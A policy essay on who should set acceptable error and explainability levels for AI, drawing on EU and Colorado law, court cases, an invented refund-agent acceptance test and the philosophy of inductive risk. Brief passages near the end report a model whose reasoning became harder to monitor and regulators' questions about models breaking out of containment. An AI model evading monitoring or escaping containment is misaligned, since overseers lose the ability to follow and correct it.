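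Euro-area banks need permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold, and EU law requires those models to have good predictive power. In its guide to such models, revised in July 2025, the European Central Bank expects banks to be able to explain models that use machine learning, and to justify extra complexity by better performance. The guide sets no level for a customer-service chatbot's answers, because the chatbot doesn't calculate capital. However, *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes US and European regulators scrutinising banks' AI agents, their cybersecurity and their ability to recover from serious disruption.

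### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) will not accept a lower level of safety because a system uses AI. The targets for catastrophic failure described earlier therefore still apply, but it is difficult to find evidence that a machine-learning system meets them. EASA wants applicants to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test the system in normal, abnormal and extreme cases. It also asks whether the human role is realistic and how the operator will detect a decline in performance.

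The evidence should increase with the risk and with how much people rely on the system. EASA's levels range from 0, for software that analyses information without any link to a decision, to 3, for systems that may operate with little or no human intervention.

EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, but Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover only supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and that generative AI will come later. In June 2026 EASA published a draft concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and concepts. According to a personal essay, mefby's *EASA AI Concept Paper*, the agency's concept paper covers large language models too. Even if that reading is right, the concept paper is guidance and not a rule.

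A general-purpose model has no set operating conditions until someone defines them. EASA's policy on tools partly avoids this problem. If a maintenance firm uses a language model to draft a repair schedule and an engineer independently checks every item, the model may not need separate approval. This exemption works only if the engineer can find the model's mistakes. If the firm relies on the draft for safety work without such a check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

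### A police force adopts a general-purpose model

Relins and Birks doubt that police officers can check a model's work in this way. A force that adopts a general-purpose model can skip the testing that is part of building a narrow tool. Safety work then becomes optional, and the force may never do it.

Police guidance usually offers two remedies, expert evaluation and human review, but Relins and Birks reject both. Experts would need agreed criteria, established methods and earlier findings, and they have none of these for most police uses of general-purpose AI. In human review of a narrow tool, an officer adds what she knows about the case to the score the tool produces. A general-purpose model produces the analysis itself, so she can find a missing fact only by going back to the evidence, which is the work the model was supposed to save. She also can't rely on how convincing the text is.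 Relins and Birks cite an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Their argument about review is too strong for some errors. Suppose an officer needs 60 minutes to summarise a file. If the model's summary gives page references, she might check each statement in 10 minutes, but she would need 45 minutes to read the whole file for omissions. The force would save a lot of time by checking only for false statements but little by checking for omissions too, so it has to decide which errors it is prepared to miss.

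Relins and Birks also object to rules that demand extra care only for "high-stakes" uses. A supervisor may use a seemingly routine incident summary to decide whether a child is at risk. Bias is also harder to measure in a general-purpose model than in a narrow tool, because testers can't easily count how often the model describes one ethnic group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed".

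They make four recommendations:

- Official guidance should treat any tool as general-purpose if a general-purpose model performs any step in it.
- Forces should prefer a narrow tool where they can build one, and record the reason where they can't.
- They should pause operational use of general-purpose models until there are tests and findings specific to police work.
- An independent body should decide when the evidence is good enough. It should be able to suspend a tool or order new tests when the model changes, and it should publish its methods.

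The study draws on other people's research and did not test a tool in a police force. It makes a good case that evidence is missing, but not that the models do worse than tired officers. Nobody has measured the quality of those officers' summaries either. A pause would also do more harm in some tasks than in others. A force could test fairly quickly how well a model finds every mention of a car in 500 reports, and by Relins and Birks's standard, a good result should be enough to end the pause for that task.

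### Colorado's rules on consequential decisions

Some American states regulate AI used for important decisions in every industry. Colorado passed a law requiring companies that build or use high-risk AI to take reasonable care. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that a narrower law replaced it in May 2026. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

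The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the bill drops the earlier act's duty of care and annual impact assessments but keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A benefits office that used an AI assistant to help decide rent support claims would have to comply, but the bill does not cover a shop's decisions about refunds.

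Finnegan, another law firm, notes two exclusions. One is for consumer chat tools not contracted or intended for use in such decisions, so the law would probably not apply if the woman used a general assistant at home and it gave her wrong advice about her rent. The other is for tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review. Relins and Birks's objection applies here, because a caseworker who reads only the summary may refuse a claim without seeing the document that supported it.

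### How a court sets a level afterwards

Where no regulator has set a level, a court may have to decide, after harm has occurred, whether an organisation took enough care. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page where the airline stated that it gave no such reductions after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

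Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, and won for negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, he had to establish five things:

1. The airline owed him a duty of care, which it did because he was its customer.
2. What the chatbot told him was untrue or misleading.
3. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate.
4. He reasonably relied on it.
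5. He lost money as a result.

The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held the airline liable even though another page of the website was correct, because a customer has no reason to think one part of a website is more accurate than another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

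The tribunal did not have to decide how many wrong answers a careful airline may give, because Air Canada supplied no information about the nature of its chatbot. An airline might have a better defence if it could show that it tested its chatbot weekly and that the chatbot gave one wrong answer in 100,000. Other courts don't have to follow the decision.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. A journalist using ChatGPT had received a false claim that Walters faced accusations of embezzlement. Walters lost partly because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and did not believe the claim. Walters also had no evidence of what a careful company in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and the court would not treat OpenAI as negligent merely for knowing that its model made mistakes.

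Moffatt asked a company about its own fares and had good reason to believe the answer, while the journalist was using a general tool and had reason to doubt it. Although the cases involved different areas of law, this contrast suggests that a general warning will protect a provider better than it protects a retailer whose agent explains the retailer's own refund policy. Both outcomes also depended partly on missing evidence about what reasonable care required.

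### An acceptance test for a refund agent

A written acceptance test would give the retailer such evidence and, more usefully, might stop it from launching a bad system. The numbers in this example are invented.

The retailer starts by listing the harms. It then has two experienced employees re-decide 3,000 old complaints without seeing the original decisions, because those may have been unfair to people who wrote poor English. They find 2,000 valid and 1,000 invalid.

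| Harm | Test | Highest acceptable rate | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refuses a valid claim | 2,000 valid claims | 2% | At most 29 refusals |
| It pays an invalid claim | 1,000 invalid claims | 5% | At most 38 payments |
| The same complaint gets different decisions | 500 complaints, each in three wordings | 3% | At most 8 with mixed decisions |
| Poor English costs a customer her refund | 300 claims the agent paid, rewritten with language mistakes | 1% | No refusals |
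| The agent gives a false reason | 400 refusals, rerun with the stated problem corrected | 5% | At most 12 still refused |
| It reveals another customer's data | 3,000 test conversations | 0.1% | No disclosures |

The limit is stricter for wrong refusals than for wrong payments because customers bear the cost of wrong refusals. The agent has to pass every row, so a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another.

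The pass marks are set below the limits to allow a margin for chance, so the test is demanding. An agent with a true rate of 1.5 per cent would fail about half the time, while one with a rate of 1 per cent would pass about 98 per cent of the time. If the retailer thinks it is rejecting too many good agents, it should test more claims instead of raising the limit.

A rate of one disclosure of personal data per 1,000 conversations would still mean ten disclosures a month, but proving a much lower rate would take far more tests. The retailer therefore lets the agent open only the record of the customer it is dealing with. The payment system, rather than the model, also blocks any refund above €50 until an employee approves it.

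Suppose the agent passes every row except the third, where 15 complaints get mixed decisions. The retailer changes the design so that the model only records the facts, and a short list of rules determines the decision. The retailer then repeats the whole test on different complaints, because an agent adjusted to the first set will probably do better on that set than on new ones.

The next step is a pilot. For four weeks the agent and the staff decide the same complaints separately, and only the staff's decisions count. For another six weeks the agent decides 5 per cent of complaints, about 700 in all, and an employee reviews each decision within a day. This second stage can reveal behaviour that old complaints can't, such as customers arguing with the agent or trying again in different words. But it is still so small that a fault affecting one complaint in 1,000 has only about an even chance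 of appearing.

Before the full launch, the retailer writes down when it will stop:

- A single disclosure of another customer's data, or a single payment over €50 without approval, stops the agent at once.
- If staff find 12 or more errors in the weekly sample of 300, they take back all refund decisions.
- Ten payments in a day on nearly identical wording suspend automatic payments until somebody has read the complaints.
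- A new version of the model has to pass the tests in the table before it decides any real claims.

The manager on duty can stop the agent without asking the director who promised the savings. The retailer also needs people to take over if it stops. If ten employees used to handle 10,000 complaints a month and the retailer keeps only four of them, stopping the agent for a month would leave 6,000 complaints unanswered, and managers would be very reluctant to follow their own rules.

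### Contracts and terms of use

The retailer can test each new version of the model before switching to it only if its contract gives it notice of updates, keeps the old version available during testing, and lets it see records of what the agent did. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, a bank should likewise validate and monitor a model it buys, even if the vendor won't share the code.

In their standard terms, providers tend to shift responsibility to the customer. They commonly warn that outputs may be wrong, make the customer responsible for checking them, restrict some uses and cap their own liability, often at about a year's fees. Suppose the retailer pays €24,000 a year and a faulty update causes €90,000 of wrong refunds. With that cap, it could recover at most €24,000 and would bear the other €66,000. A large bank may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small shop usually has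 to accept the standard ones or find another provider.

Insurance may not fill the gap. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found significant gaps in standard policies. The report also found that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, although the number in 2021 must have been small.

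A contract between provider and retailer doesn't bind the customer, who can still claim against the retailer, as Moffatt did against Air Canada. The contract only affects which of the two companies ultimately pays. The retailer might add to its customer terms that the agent's answers are not binding. *Moffatt* doesn't settle whether that would work, because the airline referred to its terms without giving the tribunal the relevant part.

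Colorado's new law limits what AI developers and deployers can agree between themselves. If a decision made with AI breaks the state's anti-discrimination laws, the developer and the deployer share liability according to their fault. Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* explains that the developer is not liable if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had not intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. The law also voids some contract clauses that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination.

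That gives developers a reason to define the intended uses of a general-purpose model narrowly, even if they know that customers use it for much more. An employer that wants to rank job applicants with such a model should therefore have that use written into the contract. If the developer refuses, the refusal is important evidence of how far it trusts the model for that job.

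## Who ought to decide

An employer and an AI developer can agree in a contract which of them pays for a hiring tool's mistakes, but the job applicants don't take part in the negotiation. Their absence matters more if choosing an acceptable error rate involves values as well as technical knowledge, because competent experts could then reach different figures. Philosophers of science have argued since at least the 1950s that such choices do involve values.

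### The argument from inductive risk

Richard Rudner gave the argument its best-known form in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, sets it out in roughly these steps:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that it is probable enough.
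3. That decision depends on a value judgement about how bad a mistake would be.
4. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner's examples come from quality control. People want much stronger evidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

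The retailer's acceptance test involves the same choice. An agent passes if it wrongly refuses no more than 29 of 2,000 valid claims. At that pass mark, an agent at the 2 per cent limit will pass about one time in 20, and an agent with a rate of 1.5 per cent will fail about half the time. If the retailer raised the pass mark to 35, the first agent would pass about one time in four, and the second would fail about one time in six. A statistician can calculate these figures but can't determine from them which pass mark is right, because the lower one protects customers while the higher one protects the retailer from rejecting a good agent.

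Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists make such choices long before they accept a conclusion. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats dosed with dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists examined the same liver slides three times. Among the 50 female rats on the middle dose, they counted 20 with tumours in 1978, 27 in 1980 and 9 in 1990. The 1990 team, working at the paper industry's request, settled its disagreements by majority vote. A pathologist who classes every doubtful growth as harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin, while one who classes them all as cancer may cause needless costs for industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have fully solved the problem, because they could recognise the higher doses from other liver damage.

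People who rate a chatbot's answers face the same difficulty. When one psychiatrist rates an answer 2 out of 5 and another rates it 4, the model's safety score already reflects a judgement about what patients need.

### Reporting probabilities and leaving the choice to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argues that scientists should state how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject it themselves. In his example, a batch of polio vaccine is probably free of live virus. The probability may be high enough for a vet to inoculate monkeys but too low for a doctor to inoculate children. Simply accepting or rejecting the batch would give either the vet or the doctor the wrong answer, and always applying the stricter standard would stop the vet from using vaccine that is safe enough for monkeys.

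Jeffrey's argument applies well to general-purpose AI. A developer that declares a model "reliable" gives the same verdict to an office worker who wants a draft and a patient who asks about ibuprofen. Separate error rates for drafts and for questions about medicines would be more useful to both.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that it is 95 per cent, and so still has to make a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses of that kind either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. Henschen thinks it fails because assigning a probability doesn't have to start an endless series of further acceptances.

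Douglas objects on more practical grounds that the officials who set dioxin limits never saw the choices the pathologists had made about doubtful slides, so they could not weigh the consequences. Henschen suggests that scientists report an upper bound that counts all the doubtful cases and a lower bound that counts none. If testers find 6 clearly dangerous answers and 24 doubtful ones among 3,000 about medicines, the rate of dangerous answers is between 0.2 and 1 per cent. With a limit of 0.5 per cent, whether the system passes depends on how the doubtful answers are counted, and whoever set the limit can decide that.

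That works for one choice, but ten choices with two options each could give 1,024 results. Testers have to settle most of these choices and should report the ones that could reverse the verdict. With that addition, Jeffrey's division of labour is workable, but somebody else still has to choose the acceptable level. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) points out that research can identify the causes of discrimination by AI but not how much risk of it is acceptable. Even when people agree on a measure, choosing a value on it is a normative decision. Koessler and colleagues describe three trade-offs in that decision: how to weigh harms against benefits, how far to consider the cost of precautions, and how to deal with uncertainty about all of these.

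### Comparing the candidates

Whoever sets acceptable levels of explainability and reliability should know how the system fails and how its failures affect people. They should not profit from lax levels, they should be accountable to the people who are harmed, and they should be able to revise the levels when the evidence changes. The table gives a rough assessment of seven candidates.

| Who would decide | Knowledge | Independence | Accountability | Speed |
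|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Best on the model, weaker on its uses | Low | Mainly to owners, customers and courts | Days |
| Legislatures | Low on technical detail | Fairly high, despite lobbying | To voters | Years |
| Regulators | Good within their sector | Fairly high | To legislators and courts | Months or years |
| Standards bodies | Good on testing | Mixed, as companies supply many of the experts | Weak | Years |
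| Outside evaluators | Good if they have access | Depends on who pays them and grants access | Weak | Weeks or months |
| Deployers and users, through the market | Good on the use, weak on the model | Low when others bear the harm | To customers and courts | Days or weeks |
| Affected people | Best on the harm, weak on the model | High from developers, though they have interests of their own | They bear the result themselves | Slow, since someone has to consult them |

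Developers can act fastest, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's instructions within days of a faulty update. But a developer earns money from a release while much of the harm falls on other people, and it can choose a comparison that makes the risk look small. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many organisations rely on "marginal risk", the difference between a model's risk and that of a chosen baseline, and apply it inconsistently. If every new model is 5 per cent riskier than the one before, each increase looks small, but after ten releases the risk has risen by 63 per cent.

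Elected legislators have the best claim to decide when some people will bear a risk for the benefit of others, because voters can remove them. However, they are slow and often avoid numbers, as EU legislators did when they wrote "acceptable" and "appropriate" into the AI Act. They still make one large decision about levels. *Normative Challenges* observes that when legislators list the high-risk uses, they treat the risk of every other use as acceptable. That includes the retailer's refund system, whatever its error rate.

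A regulator can set a level for one sector and change it without a new law. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that in Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that regulators could also forbid some uses, such as in health care or lending, while estimates of the risk are very uncertain. A ban is sensible if people have a safer alternative, but the risks of the human service they would otherwise use may be just as poorly measured. Regulators also depend on companies for much of their information, and they may be too cautious because people tend to blame them more for harm they allowed than for benefits they delayed.

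Outside evaluators don't sell the model they test, and they can repeat a developer's measurements. But nobody elected them, and being able to test whether a model gives dangerous answers to 1 patient in 1,000 doesn't give them special authority to decide that this rate is acceptable.

The market works well for the office worker because she chose the tool, sees its mistakes, and can stop using it at any time. The refund customer didn't choose the retailer's system. The woman who asks an assistant about help with her rent chose it, but if it wrongly tells her she can't claim, she may never find out and so have no reason to switch.

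People like her understand the harm better than most testers do, including what two months without help with the rent does to a family. Some of them would accept more mistakes in return for free advice at midnight, while others would rather wait for an adviser, so somebody still has to choose between their answers after consulting them.

### Standards bodies and disclosure by default

European law gives standards bodies an important role in deciding what the AI Act's general terms mean. They have the engineers to define good tests, and a common test makes products comparable. Their authority to settle ethical questions is much weaker. Most experts consulted for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) saw prohibitive barriers to civil society taking part, including the time required, the opaque and complex process, and industry's dominance. *The European approach to regulating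 AI through technical standards* adds that Europe had never before used harmonised standards and the CE mark, its sign that a product meets EU rules, to show that a product respects fundamental rights.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, consider how standards bodies could handle "hard normative questions", such as which idea of fairness to apply or how accurate a system has to be. Standards bodies could answer these questions themselves, but to do so legitimately they would have to consult widely, work openly and serve the interests of every affected group. Laux and colleagues doubt that they can, because standards work is a technical discussion that tends to exclude the public and gives industry great influence. A more varied membership might not produce an answer either. The EU's 52-member expert group on AI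 worked on ethics guidelines for nine months without agreeing on any uses to rule out.

Alternatively, standards bodies could look for a consensus that already exists in laws and treaties. ISO, the international standards organisation, tried this with ISO 26000, its standard on social responsibility. One ISO committee wanted a standard that companies could be certified against. A more diverse advisory group warned that ISO had no authority to set social obligations, which are a matter for governments, and ISO published only guidance. ISO has been similarly cautious in its later documents on AI. Its report on bias describes ways to measure fairness without defining it. Another report suggests that AI should do no worse than the people it replaces, but doesn't specify whether that means speed, accuracy or reliability.

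Laux and colleagues expected European standards for AI to leave the levels open too, and the draft on risk management does. They warn that certification can then make a product look safer than anyone has shown it to be, and that the developer or the staff who use the product end up answering the ethical questions. Staff may then be blamed for a system they had little power to change.

Laux and colleagues propose "ethical disclosure by default". Standards would prescribe a minimum set of tests, documents and public reports, and people closer to each use would choose the acceptable level, including the organisations that use the system, the people it affects, civil society groups, courts and regulators. For a hiring tool, the provider might have to publish several measures of fairness, an account of how the model reaches its results, and a record of its own ethical choices. Laux and colleagues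 compare this to how hospitals and universities already settle ethical dilemmas.

The proposal has the same advantage as Jeffrey's, since everyone gets the same evidence and each can apply a different level. It works best where the people who receive the evidence can act on it. A hospital's ethics committee can refuse to use a diagnostic tool, but a job applicant who reads that a tool wrongly rejects 6 per cent of qualified people can't make the employer buy another. The employer is also a local decision-maker and may prefer the cheaper tool. Laux and colleagues don't explain whose view should prevail when the employer and applicant disagree. A patient who uses a chatbot at home has no local institution to decide for her. Disclosure would help the applicant or the patient only if a regulator or court could act on it.

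### A public list of developers' choices

Developers also make value judgements that look like technical details. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) takes an example from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra. When Astra refused a task in tests of its dangerous capabilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. In an invented test of 100 tasks, a model that completes 5, fails 35 and refuses 60 would score 65 per cent by OpenAI's method, but 5 per cent if refusals counted as failures. OpenAI chose to risk overstating dangerous capabilities rather than understating them, which is the more cautious error. Martino Lena calls the choice defensible, but OpenAI's documentation does not identify it as a value judgement.

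Her second example concerns explainability. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, released the model anyway, and said it would not accept any further decline in monitorability. In effect, the company set its own minimum for how well people must be able to follow the model's reasoning. In her third example, Anthropic decided not to give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Days later, it committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

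Martino Lena proposes that the EU's AI Office keep a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life at which such choices are unavoidable. Each provider would record its decisions, and the principles behind them, in the taxonomy. The AI Office would not prescribe the choices, but it could compare providers, ask why one differs from the rest and challenge its reasons. She wants the next revision of the Code of Practice to include the taxonomy.

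This would address Douglas's complaint about hidden choices, and it could start soon because all three examples come from public documents. But companies might fill in the list with stock phrases. The AI Office could make that harder by also asking for the result under the alternative choice, such as 5 per cent alongside 65. If Douglas is right, value judgements occur at almost every stage of testing, so the Office would also have to pick the ones that matter most. The examples concern severe risks and company policy, but the list could also cover everyday reliability, including what a company counts as a hallucination.

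### The EU's advisers

The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* is a joint statement of 16 November 2026 by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, which both advise the European Commission. The two groups would let lower-risk uses of AI develop faster, but they want stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They also want Europe to become better able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that build it. This matters for choosing who decides, because a regulator with only the developer's test results can't judge independently, however strong its legal powers.

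Two newer bodies advise on the AI Act. The Scientific Panel consists of experts who have served in a personal capacity since June 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel contributed to the questions the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The AI Office asked the companies to identify every case in which a model had broken out of containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since. The Advisory Forum represents commercial and non-commercial interests. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that in November its members elected one co-chair from each side, an executive at the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata and a director at the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group.

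This arrangement resembles the one Jeffrey wanted. Scientists can supply the evidence, interest groups can argue about what matters, and an accountable authority can decide. But the Forum hears from organised interests, so the patient and the refund customer are represented there only if some organisation speaks for them.

### What the public expects

Unreliability was the most common concern among the Claude users interviewed for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. A version of Claude interviewed 80,508 users in 159 countries during one week of December 2025, and 26.7 per cent raised unreliability, compared with 22.3 per cent for jobs and the economy and 21.9 per cent for loss of human autonomy. Their complaints about reliability included invented citations and answers that took so long to check that they saved no time. Participants could raise several concerns, and Claude sorted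 their answers into categories. Because the participants were Claude users who volunteered, the figures don't describe the public as a whole.

A survey of 51,993 Americans by Anthropic (2026), which included people who don't use AI, produced a different order. Job loss worried 64 per cent and misinformation 52 per cent. Part of the difference may come from the method, because this survey gave people a list of 20 possible harms. It also asked whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used:

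- independent experts: 43 per cent
- the federal government: 20 per cent
- international bodies: 20 per cent
- state and local government: 19 per cent
- AI companies: 15 per cent

These results are a reason not to let developers set the level, and they are more credible because a developer published them. They are weaker support for letting experts decide, because fewer than half of respondents trusted even the experts, and people may trust experts to test a model without wanting them to decide how much harm the public should accept. In the same survey, 71 per cent wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI.

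Neither study asked anyone to choose an acceptable error rate. A survey would be a poor way to ask, because people would have to answer without hearing any evidence. A citizens' jury is one alternative. Its members, ordinary people usually chosen by lot, hear evidence and question experts before reaching a verdict.

Such a jury could set a level for rent advice. Its members might compare two assistants, each used by 1,000 people. The first answers everyone immediately but wrongly tells 40 of them that they can't claim. The second misleads only 10 but refers 300 to a human adviser, whom they must wait two weeks to see. A jury that prefers the second has decided that preventing one wrong answer is worth making at least ten people wait. Jurors don't need to know any statistics to make that choice. However, the organisers influence the result by choosing the options and the evidence, and a few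 dozen people have no mandate to bind everyone else. A jury's verdict is therefore better used as advice to an elected or otherwise accountable body.

### Dividing the work

Since every candidate has a serious weakness, it makes sense to give each the part it does best. Legislators could decide how much harm is tolerable, standards bodies could define the measures, developers and deployers could supply the evidence, and independent evaluators could check it. A regulator would then decide whether a system may be used.

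After hearing from claimants, legislators might decide that the rent assistant may mislead no more than 1 in 200 people entitled to help. A standards body would specify how to choose the test cases and mark the answers. The charity or company offering the assistant would run the test, and an evaluator would repeat it on cases the developer had never seen. The regulator could suspend the assistant if it failed.

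This division makes it easier to keep up with new models. Models change every few months, but a society's view of how many people an adviser should be allowed to mislead probably changes much more slowly. If legislators state the limit in terms of harm to people, they can leave it in place when new models appear, and only the tests need updating.

Choosing the measure is harder to separate from choosing the level. Suppose the assistant flatly tells 4 of 1,000 entitled people that they can't claim, and another 11 that they "probably" can't. If only the flat statements count as misleading, the rate is 0.4 per cent and the assistant passes. If both kinds count, the rate is 1.5 per cent and it fails badly. A standards committee could therefore loosen the limit in practice without changing the number. If a choice could reverse the result, the committee should have to refer it back to the regulator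 and publish the alternatives it considered.

Legislators can't write a limit for every use of a general-purpose model. They could set limits for broad kinds of harm, such as the loss of a legal entitlement or a serious injury, and leave a regulator to apply them to each sector and justify its figures in public. They could leave the choice to the market for uses where mistakes do little harm and the user can see them, such as drafting emails. For intermediate cases such as refund decisions, a retailer could set its own error rate if it had to publish the rate and give customers an easy way to have a person reconsider a refusal.

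Evaluators need protection from the companies they check. If a developer chooses and pays its evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. A regulator could assign evaluators and pay them from a fee on all large developers. The embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI have valuable access, but that access depends on the companies' agreement.

Dividing the work can also leave nobody responsible. After a serious error, the developer can blame the standard, the standards body can blame the law, and the evaluator can blame the cases it received. One body, most naturally the regulator, should therefore make the final decision and explain it publicly, and courts should be able to review it.

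The patient at home is the hardest case because no deployer stands between her and the provider. The provider itself would have to supply the evidence for common kinds of questions that can lead to serious harm. It can estimate from its own records how many people ask about medicines each month, and a regulator could use these figures to decide which subjects need a limit first.
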